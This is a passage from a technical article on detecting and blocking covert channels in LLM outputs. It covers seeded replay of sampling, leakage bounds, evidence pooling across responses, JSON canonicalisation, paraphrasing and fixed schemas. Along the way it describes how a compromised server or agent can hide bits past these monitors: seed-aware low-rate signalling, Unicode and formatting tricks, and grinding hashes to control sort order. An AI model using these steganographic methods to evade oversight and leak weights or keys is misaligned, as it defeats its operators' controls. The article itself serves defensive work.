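Some mismatches come from the sampling software. When a filter leaves only one possible token, Ollama takes it without drawing a random number. If a checker does draw one, its later random numbers won't match Ollama's. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, also requires a more detailed log. For one common version, the server must record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token. Some versions accept any proposal that is likely enough, which gives a corrupted server more choice of tokens.

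### Removing the noise

An operator can avoid most of this by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three kinds of model operation that need them. In attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, the order also has to stay the same whether the software processes a text all at once or token by token. Replay needs this because the server generates one token at a time and the checker processes the whole text at once. With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical.

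The fixed order prevents some optimisations, so generation is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The developers of the serving program SGLang then built on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with SGLang's two faster attention programs, with most slowdowns between 25% and 45%. At that time, SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models, and its developers hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%.

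vLLM has since added a mode of its own. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA processors from compute capability 8.0 upwards, and for some AMD and Intel processors. Early tests found gaps. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the initial version on several small models and found that none of them gave batch-invariant results on their machines, although they didn't test the model that vLLM's developers had used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a later failure on NVIDIA's L4, which is within the supported range. The test ran the same prompt twice at temperature zero, once with speculative decoding and once without, and the two outputs occasionally differed. An operator therefore has to test determinism with its own model and processors before relying on it.

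If the deterministic mode works and the trusted server has the same hardware and software, the checker can reject any message with even one mismatch, so the sender can't pass off a changed token as noise. A slowdown of about a third may be acceptable for a path that carries short messages between agents. A large commercial service with several types of processor is more likely to tolerate some noise and judge each mismatch by how well noise explains it.

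### Scoring a mismatch

Counting mismatches is a crude test, because most tokens are so predictable that the seed makes no difference. When Karvonen and colleagues deliberately generated text with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of its tokens still matched the replay. Their method, Token-DiFR, therefore measures how far the sent token was from winning:

δ = (z_a + T·g_a) − (z_b + T·g_b)

Here a is the prescribed token, b is the token that was sent, z is a token's logit, g is its Gumbel noise from the seed, and T is the temperature. The score is zero if the tokens match. In the earlier example of Gumbel-max sampling, "resolved" had the highest sum, 0.11, and "fixed" had −0.70, so a server that sent "fixed" would score 0.81.

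Arithmetic noise rarely produces a score that high. In the honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% of tokens scored no more than 0.15. Roughly one in 10,000 still scored above 1.6, so a single high score does not prove tampering.

Two other kinds of check look similar but can miss a corrupted sampler. In the first, the server supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that it could write any text, run the correct model over it and submit a valid fingerprint. The second tests whether the outputs have the right statistics. It can miss a sender that uses each word at its usual frequency, and Karvonen and colleagues defeated one such test by adjusting the temperature.

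Customers can run a limited version of the check if the model's weights are public. They request greedy output, which needs no seed, and see whether each token was the most probable one. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies' scores matched the numerical precision they advertised. The other three diverged more, and two of those used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. This check would miss a dishonest company that behaves correctly at temperature zero but cheats at other settings.

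### The limit on leakage

Rinberg and colleagues use replay scores to calculate how much a sender can leak without being caught. They model weight theft as a game between a sender on the server, a receiver outside and a warden who runs the check. A random string of n bits stands for the weights. The sender wins if the receiver can reconstruct the whole string from the sender's response and the warden doesn't flag that response. The warden's policy is secure if it flags no more than a set share of honest responses and the sender's chance of winning barely exceeds 2^−n, the chance of guessing the string.

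The warden scores each token by its fixed-seed sampling likelihood, which is the probability that noise in an honest run would have produced that token under the recorded seed. Suppose the software uses inverse-transform sampling, "fixed" covers the range from 0 to 0.6, and "resolved" covers the range just above it. If noise moves the random number relative to the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the likelihood of "resolved" is about 16% when the random number is 0.59 and practically zero when it is 0.37. For Gumbel-max sampling, the warden estimates the likelihood from the gap that Token-DiFR measures.

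At each position, the tokens whose likelihood exceeds a threshold form the admissible set. To pass the check, a sender must choose from this set, so it can hide at most log2(set size) bits at that position. If the warden accepts only one token at 98 positions of a 100-token note and two tokens at each of the other two, the note can carry at most 2 hidden bits. The table for the status message allowed 100 bits for a note of this length.

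The likelihood estimate was too unreliable to use alone, because it gave about 0.1% of honest Qwen3-30B-A3B tokens the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added the token's rank among the raw logits. A token below the likelihood threshold counts as suspicious if its logit is among the highest eight, for example, and as dangerous otherwise. They allow 3 bits for each suspicious token, since log2(8) = 3, and about 17 bits for each dangerous one, since it could be any token in the vocabulary.

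The tests covered Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 500 prompts from real conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the information a sender could extract fell below 0.5% of the maximum, which is where the 200-fold slowdown comes from. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

The maximum in this comparison is the 17 bits per token that a sender could transmit if it didn't care how the text reads. Half a percent of that is about 0.09 bits. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built attacks that hide data in ordinary-looking text without access to the seed, and these carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token before any defence. So against a sender that already writes plausible text, the guaranteed improvement is closer to twofold than 200-fold. The guarantee is a worst case, though, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real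 leakage to be much lower.

The paper reports its false-positive rate inconsistently. The abstract gives a rate below 10^−2, which is 1%, and the list of contributions gives 10^−2 %, which is 0.01%. Both can be true, but the difference matters to an operator that investigates every flagged token. If the flags are independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false flag in 99% of honest 500-token responses, while a 0.01% rate would do so in 5% of them.

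Rinberg and colleagues also prove a tighter limit on leakage for cases where the receiver doesn't know the seed. Let p be the share of positions at which noise leaves more than one acceptable token, and q the number of acceptable tokens there. The sender can leak at most slightly more than p × log2 q bits per token. Their experiments suggest that p is about 0.02 and q is 2, which gives 0.02 bits per token, so leaking a 256-bit key would take about 12,800 tokens.

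This limit holds only if the seed contains more bits than the response can, each random number depends on the text so far, and the sender doesn't have time to search through many possible responses. Rinberg and colleagues suggest enforcing the last condition with a minimum output speed. They also assume in their proof that near-ties occur independently, and acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that produce more of them. A related theorem for a stricter set-up doesn't improve on this limit, because its printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token for the same values.

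They suggest that the server could reduce the remaining choice by settling near-ties with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would mostly move the problem. Suppose the rule picks "fixed" unless "resolved" leads by at least 0.05. Noise would then matter when "resolved" leads by almost exactly 0.05 rather than when the two words are tied, and this happens about as often.

### Pooling evidence across responses

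A patient sender can make each message look innocent, so the warden has to combine evidence over time. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to do this. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed a method that the warden can apply after every response without accumulating false alarms.

They first measured benign mismatches on four models, replaying 250 honest responses from each. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one difference, so an alarm that went off at any mismatch would flag too many honest responses to be useful. The server handled one request at a time in these runs, so a busy server with changing batch sizes may produce more mismatches.

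Their test therefore depends on where the mismatches occur. Roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens differed from the prescribed token where it led by the narrowest margins, compared with fewer than 0.1% where it led by the widest. The test defines seven events, each with a different minimum margin. An event occurs when a response contains a mismatch where the prescribed token led by at least that margin.

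The warden sets the seven margins using 125 honest responses and estimates how often each event occurs using another 125. To be safe, it uses an upper limit q for each rate. It then keeps a running evidence score for each event, which starts at 1. After every response it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The number λ determines how strongly the score reacts, and the warden calculates it from earlier responses only.

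Suppose an event occurs in at most 10% of honest responses and λ is 5. The score is multiplied by 5.5 when the event occurs and by 0.5 otherwise. If the honest rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a sender causes the event in every response, the score is above 1,400 after five responses.

The warden raises the alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200, so a single score of 1,400 is enough. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Another 0.5% allows for the possibility that the estimated rates were too low, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

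This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during calibration. The server also has to be honest during calibration, or the warden would learn to treat the sender's changes as normal. After a software update or a marked change in what users ask, the operator has to calibrate again.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two senders. The first didn't have the seed, so it couldn't tell which token the replay would prescribe. The second had the seed and deviated only where another token scored almost as high as the prescribed one. For each model and setting, they resampled the recorded responses into 1,000 streams of 250.

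| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Honest responses with a difference | Median responses before alarm, sender without seed | Streams with an alarm, sender with seed at its highest tested rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (dense) | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 100% at 0.036 bits per token |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 1.7% at 0.046 |
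| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0% at 0.030 |

The test detected the sender that lacked the seed in every stream and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. This is a strong argument for keeping the seed away from the component an intruder is most likely to control, for example by placing the sampler on a separate machine. But the alarm can come too late to protect a small secret. At the reported rates and typical response lengths, the sender would have leaked about 130 bits from Llama-3.2-3B by the time of the median alarm, and between 470 and 740 bits from the other three models, which is more than enough for a 256-bit key.

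The sender with the seed did much better. On the dense models, it escaped detection only when it sent fewer bits per token. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 46% of streams caused an alarm at 0.018 bits per token and none did at 0.007. On the two mixture-of-experts models, it was almost never caught, because honest mismatches were more common on those models, even at wide margins. Four models are too few to show that mixture-of-experts models are always harder to monitor, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not claim this. Across 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the undetected sender could have leaked about 2,100 bits, enough for eight keys.

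They also tried the earlier three-class rule with an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised false alarms on 98% to 100% of honest streams and never caught the sender that lacked the seed, because that sender used only highly ranked tokens, which the rule never classes as dangerous. The false alarms occurred because honest sampling occasionally prescribes a low-ranked token, and a benign mismatch there can meet both conditions for danger. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using the rule this way, but the result shows why an operator shouldn't act on single tokens.

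The operator also has to decide which messages to pool. Keeping separate totals for each user and each machine helps, because a theft might be spread thinly over thousands of users but come from one machine, or follow one account across many machines. Rinberg and colleagues propose responding to alarms in stages. The operator first limits the output of the affected user or machine, then isolates machines that cause repeated alarms and examines their software. The operator also gives users a chance to explain unusual traffic. The investigation can uncover ordinary faults too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that suppressed the most likely tokens for weeks before anyone noticed, and replay would detect errors of this kind.

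Withholding token probabilities from customers also helps, because the receivers in these experiments needed the probabilities of the leading tokens to decode the hidden bits. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface doesn't return these probabilities. A sender could still use a slower code that the receiver can read from the text alone.

### Large files and small keys

Suppose a sender can leak 0.03 bits per token indefinitely without raising an alarm. Leaking a terabyte of weights would then take about 270 trillion tokens. A server that writes 10,000 tokens per second would need about 845 years to produce them, and at $3 per million tokens they would cost the receiver $800 million. But an intruder who controlled 10,000 such servers could finish in about a month, provided that the receiver could collect all their output.

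The same server generates the 8,500 tokens needed to leak a 256-bit key in less than a second. An agent that sends a 100-token note every minute would leak the key in 85 minutes. Statistical monitoring can't reliably stop this, because the sender finishes before enough evidence accumulates.

To protect a key, an operator needs exact replay with deterministic kernels on matching hardware, and must hold each message until the check is complete. For short notes, it may be simpler to generate the text on the trusted server. Where neither is practical, the operator can keep keys off the model server or replace them before that server has written a few thousand tokens. None of these measures stops a model that has the key in its prompt.

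## Rewriting equivalent forms into one standard form

In canonicalisation, a program outside the sender rewrites every message into a standard form before passing it on. Sorting a message's keys, for example, erases any signal in their order, whether the model or the server put it there. Replay can't expose a signal that the model itself wrote, because it compares the message with what an honest server would have sent. To canonicalise safely, the operator has to know which variants mean the same thing to the receiver, because only those are safe to merge.

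### Normalisers and active wardens

Network engineers built such programs long before language models. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich explained in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001) that an attacker can send two packets marked for the same place in a stream of text but containing different letters. Some computers keep the first version and others the second, so a security monitor can't determine which one the target will read. The researchers proposed a traffic normaliser, a machine in the path of the traffic that can overwrite the second version with the first, so that the monitor and the target receive the same text.

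To find such ambiguities, they went through the packet headers and listed each field's possible values, what the values mean, how an attacker could misuse them, what the normaliser could do about it, and what that would break. They found more than 70 possible normalisations. In the section *A Systematic Approach*, they advise engineers to normalise everything they know how to normalise correctly, even against unlikely attacks, because this can also stop attacks that nobody has thought of. An operator can go through the fields of an agent's message in the same way.

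Some normalisations disrupt legitimate uses of the network. For example, each packet carries a number that limits how many machines may forward it. Raising a low number removes an ambiguity and does not harm most traffic, but it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on low numbers. Handley and colleagues also warned that a normaliser can do little about covert channels if an attacker controls both ends of a connection.

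*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) addresses the case where the sender and receiver collude. An active warden alters messages in transit instead of only reading them. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was developing such wardens, argued that a system that waits to detect an attack may react only after substantial damage has occurred.

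Fisk and colleagues introduced the term minimal requisite fidelity for the degree of accuracy that users still accept but that destroys hidden communication. It limits how far a warden can alter a message before the legitimate user notices. For images, human perception sets this limit, so the warden can add faint noise to a photograph, which ruins bits hidden in tiny differences of brightness. Noise in a packet's address would send the packet to the wrong machine, so for network traffic they worked out the permitted changes from the protocol's specification. Where a specification defines what every part means, a warden can eliminate certain channels completely, with high assurance.

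Most agent messages are a mixture. The data record has a specification, but the free-text note inside it does not.

### The procedure

Many agents exchange records in JSON, a text format that pairs each key with a value. A canonicaliser for JSON messages works in this order:

1. Parse the message into an object, meaning the program's own copy of the keys and values. Reject the message if it does not parse or if a key occurs twice.
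2. In every string, remove invisible characters, replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, and convert the result to one Unicode form.
3. In prose, reduce repeated spaces and punctuation marks to one, and use a single style of quotation mark, dash and ellipsis.
4. Sort the keys at every level of the record.
5. Write each number, date and identifier in one notation.
6. Run any program code through one formatter with fixed settings.
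7. Write a new message from the object, and send that instead of the original.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman specify the ban on repeated keys, the key order, the number format and the final output in *RFC 8785*, a published scheme for canonical JSON. The operator has to set the rules for Unicode, prose, dates, identifiers and code. Here is an invented message before canonicalisation:

```
{ "status":"ok",   "open_issues": 4.0,
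  "note":"Disk  check\u200b done…",
  "agent":"b\u0075ild-7", "retry_after":3E1 }
```

And after:

```
{"agent":"build-7","note":"Disk check done...","open_issues":4,"retry_after":30,"status":"ok"}
```

Parsing comes first because JSON lets a sender write any letter as a code. The "u" in "build" can also be written as "\u0075", so a sender can hide a bit in each letter of a string by choosing between the two spellings. A filter that searched the raw text for invisible characters would also miss a zero-width space written as "\u200b". After parsing, both spellings of the "u" are the same letter, and the zero-width space is an ordinary character that the program can delete.

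The ban on repeated keys deals with the same problem that the two conflicting packets illustrate. If "status" appears twice, some programs use the first value and others use the last, so a monitor and a receiver could read different messages.

Unicode often allows several encodings of the same visible character. For example, "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by a separate accent. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren et al.) leaves strings unchanged by design, so the operator has to convert equivalent strings to one form before applying it. Keys that were distinct when parsed can become identical after this conversion, so the operator should check for duplicate keys again.

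Numbers give a sender even more freedom, because 4.5, 4.50 and 45e-1 are equal and it can add any number of zeros. *RFC 8785* writes all of them as 4.5. It also rounds numbers to double precision, the usual 64-bit format, which can't represent every integer above about 9 quadrillion. Larger identification numbers therefore have to be sent as strings. But *RFC 8785* copies strings unchanged, so "055" and "55" remain distinct, as do timestamps that differ only in ending with "07:45:10Z" or "07:45:10.000Z". The operator therefore needs a separate rule for each type of value.

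An operator who uses standard software for *RFC 8785* may wrongly assume that the covert channel is closed. The software is mainly used for digital signatures, where the signer computes the signature from the canonical form but may send the message in its original form. The signature is valid, but the receiver still gets every extra space and unusual spelling. To close the channel, the operator has to send the canonical text itself. People may find this text harder to read because it is a single line with its fields in sorted order, but the receiving program can rearrange it for display.

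Nothing may edit the message after canonicalisation, because a later program that translates, redacts or reformats the text could reintroduce variants. Tailor guards against this with a chain of hashes, each a short value computed from a canonical message and the previous hash. If an edit skips the check, the hashes no longer match and the checking program rejects the message.

In the example status message, these rules close the channels in the key order and the optional spaces, which leaves 110 of the 127.5 bits. They help more against a cautious sender that gets only 10 to 18 bits into the note. It would need 10 to 13 messages to leak a 256-bit key, instead of six or seven.

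### Two tests

Let C(m) be the canonical form of a message m. A correct canonicaliser passes two tests:

- Applying it twice changes nothing more: C(C(m)) = C(m).
- All equivalent inputs give identical bytes: if a and b are equivalent, C(a) = C(b).

Giving all equivalent forms the same output closes the channel. If all 720 orders of six keys produce one output, the order carries no information, but if a bug leaves two possible outputs, it can still carry 1 bit. To test this, the operator can take real messages, shuffle their keys, vary the spaces, write letters and numbers in other equivalent ways, and compare the canonicalised outputs byte by byte.

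The first test is easier to run because it needs no list of equivalent messages. A canonicaliser that preserves meaning turns m into an equivalent message C(m), so by the second property m and C(m) must have the same canonical form. If a second pass changes C(m), the canonicaliser is faulty. Passing proves much less, since a program that returned every message unchanged would also pass.

A Unicode filter in *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) has such a fault because of the order of its steps. It first converts text to NFC, a standard form that joins letters and accents where possible, and then deletes format characters, including zero-width spaces. If a sender puts a zero-width space between an "e" and its accent, the space prevents NFC from joining them, and the filter then deletes the space. The output still has a separate accent, which a second pass would join to the "e", so the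 sender can still choose between two encodings of "é". Deleting format characters before converting to NFC fixes this.

The filter also misses variation selectors, invisible characters that choose between styles of a symbol, because Unicode puts them in another category. There are 256 of them, so each can carry 8 bits.

Code formatters can preserve what a program does without rewriting all equivalent forms into one. Black, a widely used Python formatter, normally puts a short list on one line, but if the author left a comma after the last item, it gives each item its own line. The comma doesn't change the list's contents, so a sender can still hide one bit in each short list unless the operator turns this feature off. Formatters also leave comments and variable names unchanged, so a sender can hide data there too.

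### Where form carries meaning

Whether two forms are equivalent depends on what the receiver does with them. A rewriting rule is lossless if it removes only what the receiver can't need, and lossy otherwise, so the same rule can be lossless in one field and lossy in another.

| Rule | Usually lossless | Lossy |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repeated spaces | English prose | Python code, file names, quotations |
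| Remove invisible characters | English prose | Persian spelling, some emoji |
| Replace look-alike letters | An English word with one Cyrillic letter | Russian names |
| Sort | Keys, unordered tags | Instructions, rankings |
| Round numbers to double precision | Most measurements | Long identification numbers |
| Replace synonyms | Rarely | Technical and legal terms |

In Python, spaces at the start of a line determine what the program does:

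```
if check_failed:
    restart_server()
send_report()
```

Adding four spaces before the last line of a program can change it from always sending a report to sending one only after a failed check. If a canonicaliser merged those four spaces into one, the program would still run, but a longer program with several levels of indentation could lose its structure. A formatter avoids this problem because it reads the structure first, then indents each level by the same number of spaces.

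Quotations have to match their source. If a log line contains two consecutive spaces and the canonicaliser removes one, a search for the quoted line finds nothing. Exempting quotations from canonicalisation lets the sender hide bits in text it only presents as a quotation. A safer method is for the sender to give a file and line number and the gateway to copy the line from the log.

Replacing look-alike letters can corrupt names written in other scripts. The first two letters of the Russian name Соня look like the Latin "C" and "o", so a rule that replaced all look-alikes would leave the name in a mixture of two alphabets. It would look right on screen, but a database search would not match it. Replacing letters only in words that mix alphabets leaves the name unchanged. However, it also leaves the English word "a" unchanged when a sender writes it with the Cyrillic letter, so the sender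 can still hide one bit each time the word occurs. An operator can prevent this by allowing only Latin letters in English prose and keeping names in a separate field.

Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting and is part of the correct spelling of many words. Dimgba and Williams used it to represent a 1 in one of their hidden codes. Their filter removed this code from every test message, but they advise testing such filters on multilingual text before deployment.

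*RFC 8785* sorts keys but keeps lists in order, because the order may matter, as it does for the steps for restarting a server. When the order doesn't matter, as with a set of descriptive tags, a sender can use it to hide information. Four tags can appear in any of 24 orders, which is enough to encode about 4.6 bits. Whether a list's order matters can't be determined from the data alone, so the operator has to specify which lists the canonicaliser may sort.

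Sorting also fails if the sender can influence what the list is sorted by. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Alfredo Metere proposes sorting unsigned images by a hash of their contents, and concludes that this leaves the sender no choice of order. But a sender that controls the images can alter a few pixels until the hashes come out in the order it wants. With four images, this takes 24 attempts on average. A hash that also depends on a secret key held by the gateway would prevent this attack, because the sender could not predict the order.

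### A monitor with lossless and lossy stages

Metere's paper, published in May 2026, describes a monitor that combines canonicalisation with lossy rewriting. He assumes that an attacker has taken over the agent, perhaps through a poisoned document, but not the program that hosts it. All outgoing text passes through one point, where these stages process it in order:

| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
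| Canonicaliser | Removes invisible characters, replaces look-alikes, and standardises Unicode, spaces and key order |
| Taint tracker | Blocks passwords and values marked as sensitive |
| Entropy scanner | Looks for blocks of encoded data |
| Replay sentinel | Flags repeated messages that differ only cosmetically |
| Noise injector | Standardises runs of spaces and punctuation |
| Semantic scrambler | Maps synonyms, contractions and sentence voice to one variant |
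| LLM scrambler | Has a language model rephrase the message |
| Timing scrambler and behavioural limits | Control when and how often messages leave |

A separate service can add cover traffic (filler messages). The canonicaliser comes first so that every later stage works on standardised text. The scanners run before the lossy stages so that they measure what the sender tried to send. If a stage crashes while enforcing its rules, the monitor blocks the message. However, if the LLM scrambler's model is unavailable, the original wording goes through, so an attacker who could overload that model would get past this stage.

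The semantic scrambler might replace "resolved" with "fixed", and turn "the server was restarted by the agent" into "the agent restarted the server". This removes the hidden bit that each choice could carry, but it can also remove meaning. In some issue trackers, for example, "resolved" includes problems that somebody closed without fixing them.

Because of such losses, Metere recommends enforcing the canonicaliser and the taint tracker from the first day and running most other stages in audit mode, where they record what they would have done but change nothing. The operator can enforce them later, after seeing how they would affect normal traffic.

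To compare the two settings, he wrote programs that hide random bits in messages and matching programs that try to recover them. He ran 20 trials for each channel and setting and calculated how much of the hidden information the monitor destroyed.

| Where the bits were hidden | Canonicaliser and taint tracker enforcing | All stages enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, variation selectors, text-direction marks, look-alike letters, key order | 100% each | 100% each |
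| Number of spaces, repeated punctuation, synonyms, blocks of encoded data | 0% each | 100% each |
| Intervals between messages | Not reported | 100% |
| Mean | 60.2% | 100% |

In the cautious setting, the monitor flagged the four channels in the second row in every trial but let them through intact. An operator who read the alerts would learn of the leak but would not have prevented it.

The 60.2% mean is a doubtful summary. It covers eleven channels, but the paper gives results in this setting for only nine, and those average 55.6%. The mean also depends on how many channels of each kind the author chose to include. It is also unclear how the canonicaliser treats extra spaces. An illustration in the paper shows it removing them, but in the benchmark it removed none of the information hidden in them. An operator would need to test what the installed version does.

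The 100% also needs caution. Metere tested a system made by his own company, Enclawed, against encoders he had written himself, so the result shows only that the monitor defeats those encoders. A second test covered synonyms, contractions and sentence voice, with 40 trials per channel. The receiver did no better than chance once the semantic scrambler was on. But this scrambler follows a finite set of rules, so a sender that knows them can signal through clause order or through synonyms the rules don't cover. The LLM scrambler should disrupt more of these signals, but Metere left it out of the benchmark because its output varies between runs.

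Tailor found that similar measures left much of the signal in place. In tests with small open models, a decoder that read unprotected messages identified the hidden state 31.5 percentage points more often than the best fixed guess. Paraphrasing reduced this advantage to 24.1 points, and sanitising reduced it to 18.1. Tailor attributes this limit to content selection, which cleaning up the form does not change.

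### Rewriting every message or only suspicious ones

Lossless rules can run on every message because they need very little computation. Paraphrasing can introduce errors, so an operator may prefer to paraphrase only the messages that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams tested this approach in November 2026.

They generated ordinary answers with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and hid messages in the answers in three ways. Rank encoding controlled the choice of every token and carried one bit per token. Synonym encoding replaced a few words according to a shared codebook and carried one to four bits per answer. The third method used invisible Unicode characters. The main comparison used 104 answers for which all three methods worked, along with an unaltered version of each.

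The rewriter was Gemma-2-2B, a small model using greedy decoding, with instructions to change the wording and syntax but keep the meaning and facts. The detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on the probabilities that Gemma-2-2B and a second small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave to the text. The researchers tested the detector at a strict setting, which aimed to flag only 1% of clean answers, and at a more sensitive one. The Unicode filter ran whenever a separate scanner found suspicious characters.

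| Out of 104 | Always rewrite | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-encoded messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym-encoded messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Unicode messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

"Stopped" means the receiver could not recover the complete message. A rewriter that had stopped 103 of the 104 synonym messages stopped only one when used with the strict detector, because the detector let the others pass unchanged.

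The paper's examples suggest why. Rank encoding forced the model into odd choices such as "calenders" and "schedulING", which make the text improbable. A synonym message could differ from the clean answer by a single word, such as "important" in place of "crucial". Both words are natural, so the detector has little evidence of a hidden message. A sender that wants to avoid detection would therefore choose synonyms.

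Where hidden messages are rare, most of the messages flagged by the sensitive detector would be clean. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages carry bits in their synonyms. At the rates in this test, rewriting every flagged message would stop seven of the ten but also change about 3,360 clean messages.

It is less clear how much harm rewriting does. In a smaller test, the clean answers that the system rewrote had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The same model rewrote and scored the answers, and no people judged the results. One rewritten answer about time management advised students to take breaks, which the original had not mentioned. That addition is harmless in general advice, but an agent might act on an invented instruction in a status report.

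The security results also have limits. A receiver that fails to recover a whole message may still learn part of it. Rank encoding showed little sign of this. After rewriting, 469 of the 946 bits the decoder returned were correct, about as many as guessing would give. The researchers also let an attacker switch methods after each failure under the sensitive setting. By the last of four rounds, this attacker had got complete messages through in 12 of 48 cases, compared with 6 for an attacker that never switched. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

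Paraphrasing with a model also fails the second test for a canonicaliser, since two equivalent inputs can produce different outputs. A sender with its own copy of the rewriter could try several wordings and submit one whose rewritten version carried the right bit. Dimgba and Williams did not test such a sender. Random rewriting with a secret seed would make this search harder, but it was no better than greedy rewriting against the attackers they tested. Synonym messages survived 10 of 312 random rewrites (3.2%) and 1 of 104 greedy ones (1.0%).

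An operator can therefore apply the lossless rules to every message without a detector. For prose, rewriting everything gives much better protection than relying on a strict detector, but the receiver must be able to tolerate changes in wording and occasional errors. If it can't, the operator can replace the prose with a fixed schema.

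## Replacing free text with a fixed schema

A fixed schema specifies a message's fields, their order and the values each field may take. This limits how many different messages are possible, so the cap on hidden bits is the same whether the serving software or the model is sending them. In the example status message, an operator could replace the 100-token note with one of eight codes, such as "disk full" or "check passed", which would cut the note's capacity from 100 bits to 3. However, the agent could then report only what the codes cover, and some models make more mistakes when writing in a fixed format.

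### How constrained decoding works

Serving software can force a model's output to fit a schema through constrained decoding. At each position, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the formula:

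q(v) = p(v) × 1[v is valid] / Z

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v before masking, and q(v) is its probability after masking. The bracketed term is 1 for a valid token and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the valid tokens. Only one continuation is valid where the schema fixes the next key, so the output can vary only where the schema leaves a value open.

Masking can change what a message means. Suppose a status field accepts only "fixed" and "open", but the model gives "unclear" a probability of 90%, "fixed" 6% and "open" 4%. After masking, "fixed" has 60% and "open" 40%, so the agent reports a status that originally had a probability of at most 6%. The entropy of the choice also rises from 0.57 to 0.97 bits, so a sender that keeps to the usual frequencies can hide more information in the field. Adding "unclear" to the accepted values avoids both problems.

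The mask also works one token at a time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that it blocks tokens that would immediately break the format but doesn't account for what the allowed tokens lead to. If the only permitted actions are "restart_now" and "wait", a model that would otherwise write "restart later" can begin with "restart", and the mask then forces it to continue with "_now".

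Constrained decoding runs in the serving software, so a corrupted server can skip it. A gateway outside the sender therefore has to check every finished message against the schema. Honest services need this check too. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), three models answered questions about 115 meeting transcripts while the providers enforced the schema, and only 96%, 87% and 81% of the responses passed validation. An operator that also replays outputs has to record the schema with the other settings, because masking disallowed tokens can change which token the seed selects.

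A message that passes validation can still contain any permitted value, true or false. On text sources, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's responses fitted the schema, but only 82.5% of the values exactly matched the correct answer. Exact matching is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the answer is "American", but some errors were real. One meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, and a model wrote "25 to 35". The schema accepts both, so a sender could signal by choosing between them, and the wrong value would look like an ordinary mistake.

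Asking for a data format makes honest answers slightly more uniform. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated an earlier test of open requests such as "Name a tree", but asked for the answers in a data format. The average surprisal of the answers fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits as models gave the most common answers more often, although only six models changed significantly when considered individually. This doesn't lower the cap, because a sender can still name any tree that the field accepts.

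### Designing for few values

The schema's designer determines how many bits the sender can hide. The table compares loose and tight versions of the same fields.

| Loose design | Hidden bits | Tight design | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender may omit any of five fields that hold their default value | 5 | All fields required | 0 |
| Two names for one action | 1 | One name | 0 |
| A string of 20 lowercase letters | 94 | One of eight codes | 3 |
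| Confidence from 0 to 100 | 6.7 | Low, medium or high | 1.6 |
| Number of open issues, 0 to 15, written by the sender | 4 | Gateway counts the issues | 0 |

An optional field gives the sender two ways to express the same thing. If omitting "priority" means the same as writing "normal", the sender can encode one bit in the choice between them. Requiring the field removes that bit. Adding a "none" value to the required field brings it back, unless a rule determines when "none" is correct, because the sender again has as many options as before.

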